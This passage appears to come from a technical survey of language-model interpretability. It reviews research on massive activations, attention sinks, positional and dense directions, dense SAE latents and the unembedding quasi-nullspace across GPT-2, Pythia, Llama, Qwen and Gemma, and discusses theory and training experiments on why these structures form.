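Recent papers have not clarified the vocabulary. Mao and colleagues describe massive activations as a small number of channels with exceptionally large magnitudes, which would describe outlier dimensions equally well, but the activations they measured are token-specific. In one example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, the input coordinate that triggers the massive activations was 8.8 on the first token and between -0.8 and 1.0 on the other four. Owen and colleagues use a criterion that depends only on the size of the largest value, not on how many tokens have large values at the same coordinate. They found massive activations on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, which makes the boundary between massive activations and outlier dimensions less clear in these models.

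### Attention sinks

In 2023 Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. To process long texts with limited memory, they let each token attend only to recent tokens, but the models then performed poorly. Performance recovered once the models could also attend to the first few tokens, even though those tokens contained no useful information about the most recent text.

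Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the observation into a score. For a text of $T$ tokens and a head with attention weights $a_{ik}$ from position $i$ to position $k$, the score of position $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}.$$

This is the average weight that position $k$ receives from itself and all later positions. A head has a sink on the first token if $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.3, and the model's score is the percentage of its heads with such a sink. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the threshold. The score tends to fall as texts get longer, so they compare models on texts of 64 tokens.

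By this measure, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL have a sink on the first token, as do 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Instruction tuning barely changes the figures for the LLaMA models but reduces Mistral-7B's to 88%. With a stricter threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.3, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports lower figures of 46% for LLaMA 3.1 8B, 73% for the 70B model and 78% for the 405B model. Nearly all heads in the 7B and 8B LLaMA models therefore have a sink at the 0.3 threshold, but many heads in the 8B model still give a good part of their attention to other tokens.

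Sinks also appear in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters, so a small testbed could have them if it were trained on ordinary text. The inputs don't need to be meaningful, since between 70% and 91% of heads in the four models still have a sink on random tokens.

Repeating a single token has a much larger effect, leaving no head in the Mistral and LLaMA models with a sink on the first token. These models encode only the relative positions of tokens, so identical tokens have identical vectors. Gu and colleagues show that all the repeated tokens acquire massive activations and share the attention. GPT2-XL has a separate learned vector for each position, which keeps the first token distinguishable, and 62% of its heads still have a sink there. A researcher who tests a circuit on highly repetitive prompts could therefore be studying a LLaMA model in an unusual state, though GPT-2 might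 be in a fairly normal one.

A sink contributes little content to a head's output. Each head scores every position it can attend to by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector, then averages the value vectors, giving more weight to positions with higher scores. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key and value are much shorter than those of other tokens, but its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it scores high while adding only a short vector to the average. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the tokens with massive activations contribute almost the same vector to every later position, and that this vector is very similar across texts.

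The attention a sink receives can vary with the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts with strong and weak sinks in Pythia 410M and found that the difference was concentrated in the middle and late layers. Some heads are mostly inactive and attend to tokens other than the sink only on certain prompts. The weight on BOS could therefore show whether the pattern a head responds to is present, even though BOS itself contributes a constant. Tracr's counting heads are an extreme case because their weight on BOS encodes the answer.

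### The collapse onto one direction

Earlier researchers had noticed that activations in the middle layers of language models seem to collapse onto very few directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations cause both this and attention sinks. They stack the vectors of all $T$ tokens of a text into a matrix $X$ and use its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The share of the first direction is

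$$p_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

They also compute the entropy of all the shares, which is close to zero when one direction dominates.

Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value is at least as large as what the matrix has along any direction one chooses. If one chooses the direction of the BOS vector, then

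$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors align with BOS. Even with no alignment at all, $p_1$ must be at least $M/(M+R)$. Suppose a text has 64 tokens and the BOS vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then $M/R = 10{,}000/63 \approx 159$, and the first direction has a share of more than 99%.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models, including Pythia, LLaMA3, Qwen2 and Gemma. At the layer where the BOS vector became very long, the entropy fell and the share of heads with a sink rose. They tested the causal claim in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first layer's MLP writes to the BOS token. The BOS vector stayed within twice the length of the others, the entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and no sinks formed. This result is much stronger evidence than the correlation, although the deletion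 removes everything the MLP writes to BOS, not only the massive values.

They interpret the result as a compression phase, in which the model keeps high-level context in a few dominant directions and discards redundancies. The theorem does not support this, because one long vector is enough to dominate the matrix whatever the vectors on the other tokens are, even if they are completely unchanged. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1-8B the leading direction lost almost all of its share once they left out the first position, which suggests that the collapse there mostly concerns that position. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that their probes worked best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth, so the information they tested for is still easy to read from these layers.

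Sinks do not always require massive activations, either. Owen and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model with one billion parameters, using a simple squashing function in place of normalization. Its largest activation was 47, compared with 1,416 in the standard version. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. Adding one of the two features to a testbed would therefore not necessarily produce the other.

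### Differences between model families

Many interpretability studies use GPT-2 or Pythia because these models are small and open, but they are a poor guide to newer families. The table lists the measurements for GPT-2 (OpenAI), Pythia (EleutherAI), Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) and Gemma (Google). A dash means that no study discussed here reports a result.

| Family | Massive activations | Effect on perplexity of setting them to zero | Attention sinks |
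|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | On the first token | Almost none | 77% of heads in GPT2-XL; 62% when one token repeats |
| Pythia | On BOS; from layer 5 in the 410M model, whatever the text | – | From 14M parameters; more widespread in larger models |
| Llama | On the first token; in LLaMA2-7B also on the first full stop or line break | Collapse | 92% of heads in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B; none when one token repeats |
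| Qwen | On BOS, in several stages, in Qwen2 7B | – | On the first token; secondary sinks in some distilled models |
| Gemma | Gemma 1 and 2: only with BOS; Gemma 3: with or without BOS | From almost none (Gemma-3-12B) to collapse (Gemma-7B) | On BOS in Gemma-7B |

Attention sinks begin at different depths in different models. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that the sink in Llama-3.1-8B forms at layer 1. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) shows that the sink in Qwen3-4B becomes prominent only after layer 7, where the length of the first position's vector also rises sharply. A researcher studying layer 5 would therefore see the sink in the Llama model but mostly miss it in the Qwen model.

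Some models form additional sinks in much later layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* ran 500 math solutions through several models. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, turned 214 tokens into secondary sinks, nearly all at layer 22. Llama-3.1-8B had none. Excluding the first token may therefore avoid sinks in some models but not in others.

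Gemma 3 has the most extreme activations. Some exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models at higher precision. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models, the largest activations keep growing from layer to layer, whereas in LLaMA2 they stay flat. Owen and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma normalizes both each layer's input and the output it adds to the residual stream.

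Recordings like these do not show why training produces the structure or which interpretability methods it disturbs. They also require access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot make them for closed frontier models. Size alone is unlikely to eliminate the structure, since Oh and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B still breaks when they delete the few weights that produce its massive activations. But even a model's predecessor may not show whether the model has massive activations. OLMo-7B collapses without them, and its successor, OLMo-2-7B, has none.

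## Measurements of trained models: positional and dense directions

SAEs assume that each feature is active on only a few tokens. This is reasonable for a feature that represents mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but a model needs some information almost everywhere. For instance, knowing how far into the sentence the current word is helps a model predict a full stop. Researchers have found position and several other kinds of information along directions that are active on a large share of tokens. Like outlier dimensions, these directions remain in a dataset after a researcher drops the few tokens with massive activations.

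### Position in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds learned position vectors to the token embeddings before the first layer. These vectors can be read directly from the weights, and they form a kind of helix. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) shows that the pattern persists in the intermediate layers. It plots activations, averaged over texts and layers, along every pair of six principal components, and position forms a clear pattern in all 15 plots. The paper takes this as a sign of high dimensionality, but six dimensions are few for a residual stream with at least 768.

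*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) separates position from content by averaging. It splits the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all activations, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average difference from $\mu$ at position $t$, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average difference from $\mu$ in text $c$, and the last term is the remainder. In models including GPT-2 and Llama-2, the position vectors form a smooth curve close to a low-dimensional subspace. They are nearly perpendicular to the text vectors, so removing the position subspace should remove little information about a text's subject. The exception is the last few layers, where the curve can collapse.

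Position accounts for a large part of the variance at GPT-2's input. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculated that differences between tokens account for 40% of this variance, using the 1,000 most common tokens. Two occurrences of the same token differ at the input only in their position vectors, so position must account for the other 60%. When they gave every coordinate equal weight, the tokens' share rose to 90%, so most of the positional variance must lie in a few coordinates with an unusually large scale.

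Subtracting the learned position vectors from the input's directions would not remove positional information from later layers, because some heads write it again elsewhere. Adler and colleagues looked for heads whose output they could not predict from the average attention between pairs of tokens. In GPT-2 small, five of these heads carried positional information, four in layer 1 and one in layer 2 (counting from 0). They checked this by subtracting each head's average output for the current token from its output, then fitting the remainder as a smooth function of position to measure how much of the variation was positional.

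Removing this rewritten copy of the position raised the model's loss by 0.0117 nats, 38 times as much as the control edits did, and its perplexity by about 1.2%. The model clearly uses the copy, but performs only slightly worse without it. The finding also fits an observation in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* that GPT-2's activations at layers 0 and 1 are nearly orthogonal, which means the positional curve in later layers can't simply be the original one carried forward.

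### Position without position vectors

Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Attention scores therefore reflect the distance between two tokens, and the model adds nothing positional to the residual stream. Adler and colleagues found that every occurrence of a token had exactly the same vector at the input of Gemma-2-2B.

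*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) finds positional information in Pythia's residual stream, although Pythia has no position matrix in its weights. Attention alone can put it there. A head that attends equally to all tokens so far gives the BOS token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$, so the amount of BOS content in its output falls as $i$ increases. A later layer can read position from that amount.

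Position is harder to isolate in rotary models than in GPT-2, where a researcher can look up the position vectors and compare activations with them. In a rotary model, the researcher has to estimate position from the activations, where it may overlap with other information. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* found a clear positional pattern in a LLaMA model only along the first few components, which suggests that the model encodes position in fewer dimensions than GPT-2 does.

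Learned position vectors are not always compact either. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares two versions of NeoBERT, a model that reads text in both directions. The first two principal components of the position vectors account for only 23.4% of their variance in the ordinary version, but 94.1% in a version that keeps position in 48 separate coordinates. Giving position a separate subspace can therefore change how a model learns to encode it. Tracr also separates position from everything else, and its encoding, with one coordinate per position, differs greatly from the smooth curves in GPT-2.

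Models also track other kinds of position. In 2025 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count characters, although it receives tokens of varying length. They found that it represents the number of characters since the last line break as a point on a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Attention heads then rotate the curve so the model can compare the count with the line width.

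Because the counts lie on a curve, a linear readout can peak at a particular count, such as 40 characters, whereas along a straight line it could only rise or fall steadily. An SAE has no curved latents, so it covers the curve with a family of latents, each active over its own range of counts. A researcher who examined these latents one by one could mistake a single quantity for many separate features.

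### Dense latents and their opposites

Position also turns up when researchers look at the SAE latents that fire most often. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined the densest latents in many SAEs that they had trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The SAEs differed in size and other respects, but the same few latents kept appearing:

- The densest latent fires on about 40% of tokens, more strongly the later they come in the text.
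- The next fires on about 35% of tokens, more strongly the earlier they come, but leaves out the first position.
- A latent for the first position fires on about 30% of tokens.
- A latent that fires on about 20% of tokens responds most strongly to repetition, such as lists of dates or chapter numbers.

The latent for the first position is dense because it is also active on many other tokens. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, so first tokens make up only 1.6% of the data, and about 95% of the tokens that activate the latent must be at other positions. Its values there are mostly much smaller and follow no pattern they could recognize. They suspect that other activations happen to overlap with the first token's direction, and this interference would make the latent dense even though the underlying feature is sparse.

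They also noticed that some dense latents are paired with another latent that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. They conjecture that the SAE failed to optimize properly and that this latent cancels unwanted activity in the denser one.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, explain the opposites differently. Keeping to the 10% threshold for dense latents, they calculate an antipodality score for each latent $i$,

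$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e$ is the direction a latent reads from the activation and $d$ is the direction it writes to the reconstruction. If both directions of another latent are nearly opposite to those of latent $i$, both cosines are close to $-1$ and the score is close to 1. Two near-identical latents would score equally high, but they found no such duplicates. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for two types of SAE and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

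On their account, each pair of latents represents a single line. SAE latents cannot be negative, so a quantity that varies above and below its midpoint needs two latents, one for each side. The number of dense latents is then larger than the number of dense directions.

The two explanations differ in when the latents should fire. Latents that cancel each other must fire on the same tokens, while latents that cover two halves of a line should fire on different tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues report that the active member of some pairs switches when the topic of the text changes, which supports their account for those pairs. This finding does not rule out cancellation in the pair for GPT-2's first position, where the second latent seemed to have no meaning of its own.

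### The retraining test

To test whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then deleted the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They did this for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

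The SAE trained without the dense subspace developed far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. If training produced dense latents whatever the data, new ones should have appeared in the remaining directions, so these latents depend on something particular in the model's activations. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, and longer training did not reduce it.

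Deleting the subspace does not settle what the dense latents represent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that some may be noisy sums of many sparse features, and the deletion would remove those too. The control deleted the same number of latents, but not necessarily the same amount of variance. Deleting a few high-variance directions might change an SAE's solution more than deleting many minor ones.

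The test also covers only the model's last layer, and that layer is unusual. Dense latents become more common in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, and the subspace they span there is very different from the one in layers 10 to 22. The result may well hold in the middle layers, where researchers use SAEs most, but this experiment does not show it.

Training settings can make latents dense. Gao and colleagues found that their GPT-2 SAEs developed many dense latents when 512 latents could be active per token, in a model whose activations have 768 coordinates. With that many, an SAE can do well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them all the time. These latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

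### Six classes of dense latents

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then tried to work out what dense latents represent. They took Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and used automatic tests to sort its dense latents into six classes.

| Class | What the latent follows | Test | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Text position in all layers; the others mainly before layer 10 |
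| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | Steering moves the output towards that idea in over 75% of the cases where it changes it | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions that hardly affect the logits | More than 0.2 of the latent's reading direction lies in the 10 weakest | Last layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter | Last layer |
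| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| PCA | The first principal component | Cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 | Various layers |

The AUC in the table is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The cutoffs are illustrative, and a few latents pass more than one test.

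To study position, the researchers projected the model's activations onto each latent's direction in 5,000 texts and compared the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the beginning of the text. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted, which suggests that it tracks actual paragraphs rather than line breaks.

The meaning of a context-binding latent seems to change from one text to the next. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same latent fired on healthcare and its opposite on press conferences. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's phrases the continuation resembled more.

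For the 11 pairs that steered most successfully, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may therefore act as slots that hold whatever the text is currently about, though the researchers concede that they could instead represent some general property that is hard to put into words. If they are slots, any fixed label for one will be wrong in most texts.

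In the PCA class, a pair of opposite latents usually reconstructs most of PC1, but most other dense latents have little in common with even the first five principal components. Capturing the directions with the most variance therefore does not fully explain dense latents. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents neither removed the latents aligned with PC1 nor produced significantly more of them. The six classes together cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

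### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix ranks a set of perpendicular directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. A component along one of the lowest-ranked directions hardly changes any logit, so researchers call the space these directions span a quasi-nullspace. Direct logit attribution would give anything written there a score close to zero.

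*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the last 5% of these directions in the LLaMA2 models and found that they are mainly used for attention sinks. Cancedda had expected them to carry information over long distances without disturbing the next prediction. In LLaMA2-13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector to the first token, almost entirely in these directions. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it. It is very probably the first token's massive activation, described by direction instead of by coordinate.

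Two experiments support the link. Removing the weak directions from the first token alone made the loss jump. Cancedda also swapped the content of these directions between texts, position by position. This changed only later tokens, because the first token's vector is the same in every text, and the loss did not jump. When he kept the weak directions, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

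This explains how a model can store a huge vector without ruining its predictions, but not why many SAE latents would read these directions on ordinary tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that only 0.4% of the latents in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B pass their test for the nullspace class. Three quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

Some of them seem to control how confident the model is. A component in a weak direction increases the divisor in the final RMSNorm, which shrinks everything else the unembedding reads. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 98%. If the model adds a component that doubles the vector's length and has no direct effect on the logits, they become 2 and 0. The tokens stay in the same order, but the first token's probability falls to 88% and the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty,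 rises from 0.09 to 0.37 nats.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing the activation along a latent's direction at a constant value, which removes the information it carries. For some nullspace latents, this changed the output's entropy much more than it did for 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the pair with the largest effect made the model more confident, as the mechanism predicts. The effect was much smaller when they repeated the edit with the RMSNorm divisor frozen at its original value, so most of it must pass through the divisor. A method that always freezes the divisor would miss that part of the effect.

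Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that some of them may track attention sinks instead, which would connect their results with Cancedda's.

### The SAE as a measuring instrument

Some very dense latents fit none of these explanations well. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, list six "hyperactive" latents in public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B that fire on more than 90% of tokens. One in layer 15 fires on 96.67% of tokens, although it was automatically labelled as responding to mentions of climate change. Other latents have extreme activations on the BOS token, including one labelled as a latent for monetary values, which reaches 156.

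These examples show that the labels are unreliable, but a direction with a bad label can still be meaningful. A latent that fires on nearly every token may represent something close to a constant. An SAE already has a fixed offset for constants, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a group of dense latents in Gemma Scope whose directions align with this offset. Such latents would be partly redundant, even though the constant is real. Ronge and colleagues did not retrain the SAEs without these directions, so their examples do not show whether the latents come from Llama or from the training of its SAEs.

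A more basic difficulty is that sparsity cannot identify dense directions. If a model always uses two directions at once, an SAE could rebuild the same activations from two other directions in the same plane with no more active latents, so nothing in its training favours the pair the model uses. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may explain why they had trouble separating latents for sentences from latents for paragraphs. The retraining test is evidence for the subspace as a whole but not for the individual latents in it.

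Dictionary methods can also learn directions that depend on the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In one dictionary for Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 of roughly 32,000 entries had a close match in a dictionary trained from a different random start. Most of the matching entries corresponded to single neurons, while entries without a match stayed closer to their random starting values. GPT-2's densest latents appear much more stable, since Gao and colleagues found them in every SAE they examined. But these latents could recur because of a bias that all SAEs share rather than because of structure in the model.

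The best evidence comes from measurements that don't need an SAE. Researchers can find positional structure by averaging activations over texts, and the nullspace by decomposing the unembedding matrix. The dense latents agree with both results. The evidence for context-binding latents is weaker because it depends on directions found with an SAE, although steering along those directions does change the model's output.

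## Theory and training experiments on why the structure forms

A compiler like Tracr writes only the weights a program requires, whereas training keeps any weights that lower the loss, including some that work around awkward parts of the architecture. The optimizer also favours some solutions for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers mostly trace attention sinks to the softmax function, massive activations to normalization, and outlier dimensions to the optimizer, but the causes overlap.

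### A head with nothing to do

Because softmax weights must sum to one, a head can stay idle only by attending to a token that contributes little to its output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest, so attending to BOS adds almost nothing to the residual stream and is an approximate "no-op".

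*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that one task of this kind cannot be solved without a sink. Each text begins with BOS, followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a trigger mark. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after BOS up to and including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero. As a single softmax head's worst-case error approaches zero, its attention weight on BOS must approach one at every position except the trigger.

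The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token a weight of 0.2 at a position where the output should be zero. In a shorter text containing only BOS and that token, the weight would be at least as large, and no other token could cancel its contribution. The head must therefore map the token's vector to almost zero. Because the content is random, the same would have to hold for many tokens with clearly different content. The head could then not produce the different averages these tokens require at the trigger. Giving weight to BOS doesn't cause this problem because BOS is never included in an average.

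For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that in at least one layer, some position other than the trigger must put nearly all its attention weight on BOS. He also constructs a ReLU attention head that solves the task perfectly without a sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. Small models he trained on the task formed sinks with softmax attention and none with ReLU, as the theorems predict.

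A head in a language model rarely has to output exactly zero. If it adds a small unwanted vector, the loss rises slightly, and later layers may correct the error. The proof therefore explains why a sink is useful for such a head, but not why it is necessary.

Experiments on language models also point to softmax. Gu and colleagues replaced it with sigmoid attention, in which the weights needn't sum to one, and found no sinks in models of up to one billion parameters. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a smaller change, which they call softmax-1:

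$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator has the same effect as adding a token with a score of zero and no content. A head can then give every real token a weight near zero by making all its scores strongly negative. In a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters, this change reduced the first token's share of all attention from 46% to 4% without making predictions worse.

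Softmax forces a head to put its attention somewhere. That place is usually the first token because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, which makes the first token the only one that every position can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues removed the mask among the first ten tokens, the fifth became the sink. Gu and colleagues trained a model in which the first five tokens could all attend to one another, and its sinks were spread among those five.

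### Sinks as a limit on mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that sinks also have the wider purpose of limiting how much attention mixes information between tokens. Repeatedly averaging the vectors of different tokens makes them more alike. In a linear network without residual connections, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. Residual connections counteract this, but the paper argues that deep models with long contexts still risk mixing too much, and that heads reduce this risk by attending to BOS, since they then mix very little.

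The paper supports this with a bound on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{a}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{a}^{(1)}.$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a difference. Each path goes from token $i$ to token $j$ through one token per layer, and each $\bar{a}$ sums the heads' attention weights for one step, plus a term for staying at the same token. Attention weight on BOS contributes nothing to paths that start at other tokens, so sinks lower the upper bound. This doesn't guarantee lower sensitivity, however, and the derivation ignores how the change would alter the attention weights.

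The paper also tests the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the other tokens' vectors change. The vectors change much more when BOS is missing. But Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 7B stops working without BOS, so the greater sensitivity could be a result of that failure.

Training new models avoids this problem. If sinks limit mixing, models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. The paper's models each had 120 million parameters and were trained on 5 billion tokens, differing only in the length of their training texts. Those trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, while those trained on much longer texts developed many. Their validation losses were similar.

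In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. When they trained on only the first 256 positions of each text, 42% of heads had attention sinks, compared with 46% when they used 4,096 positions. When they kept the long texts but left the first 1,023 positions out of the loss, the share fell to 13%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1.

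This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sinks mainly prevent too much mixing, because a model trained only on predictions with a long context should need that protection most. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest instead that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens by drawing attention away from distant ones. The small models may have lacked sinks at short lengths because they had less training. Both groups' results are compatible with the no-op account, which doesn't depend on what a head's inactivity prevents.

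### Which training choices matter

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* also tests the role of BOS. Developers usually join documents and cut them into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin in the middle of a document. The paper compares this arrangement with one that puts BOS at the start of every piece, using models with 120 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens.

| BOS in training | BOS in testing | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
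|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 65% | 2.70 |
| Always first | Yes | 91% | 2.69 |
| Always first | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A model can form a sink without BOS, but if BOS always came first in training, the model depends on it. This may explain why some Gemma models have massive activations only with BOS and predict badly without it.

Gu and colleagues varied the training of Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. Sinks emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a run of 20,000 and then became stronger. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them, even when the models trained for longer to compensate. With too little training data, the models overfitted and developed no sinks.

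Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, had a large effect on sinks at high settings. The share of heads with sinks was 15% without weight decay, 18% at the usual setting of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5. At 5.0 the sinks disappeared, and the model predicted much worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar effect in a model with 7 billion parameters, where turning off weight decay reduced the share from 46% to 34%. Doubling the training data raised the share to 63%.

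They found that head size had an even larger effect. Only 4% of heads had sinks when each head had 8 dimensions, compared with 46% at 128 dimensions. Smaller heads also reduced the model's total attention capacity, but the share was still only 11% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions, which kept the total constant. They attribute this to a head needing enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all the other keys.

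### From a massive activation to a constant key

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also traced how massive activations produce sinks in existing models. The process begins in an early MLP. Most current models use a design called SwiGLU, which computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),$$

where $\text{SiLU}(z)$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. The MLP multiplies two linear functions of the same input. If SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, every output coordinate $k$ is therefore a quadratic function of $h$. For the massive coordinates in LLaMA2-7B, a single direction $s$ dominates this function:

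$$\text{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2.$$

Doubling the input's component along $s$ makes the output four times as large. The massive coordinates have nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and keep almost the same ratio to one another.

The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Apart from normalization, early attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns its vector towards $s$. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries produce massive activations when they come first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

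The layers that follow add values to the massive coordinates that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the massive activations persist. Each of these layers reads them through normalization. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, one of size 3,000 and the others of size 1. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3000^2 + 767}{768}} \approx 108.$$

RMSNorm, with every $\gamma$ equal to 1, reduces the large coordinate to $3000/108 \approx 27.7$ and the others to about 0.009. The other 767 coordinates together have a length of about 0.26, less than 1% of the large one. The next layer therefore receives almost identical inputs from two tokens that have the same massive coordinate, even if their content is completely different.

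A head computes a token's key by multiplying this normalized vector by a matrix. In the example, the key is close to 27.7 times a single row of that matrix, whatever the text. If the head's queries line up better with this fixed key than with the keys of ordinary tokens, the head has a sink.

Raising the massive activation from 3,000 to 12,000 barely changes the normalized coordinate, which stays at 27.7 because no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{768}$ after RMSNorm. This is consistent with the 7-billion-parameter models, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 without producing more sinks.

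Mao and colleagues tested the assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. It was roughly true in LLaMA-2-7B but not in the other five models they examined. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was only 0.23. They derived the quadratic growth without this assumption. Let one coordinate of the MLP's input have the value $x$ and keep the others fixed. When $x$ is very large, SiLU lets through the entries of $W_{\text{gate}}h$ that grow with $x$ and shuts off those that fall. The entries of $W_{\text{up}}h$ also grow in proportion to $x$, so the output approaches

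$$x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j \omega_j,$$

where each $\omega_j$ is a column of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled to length 1, and the $\alpha_j$ depend only on the weights.

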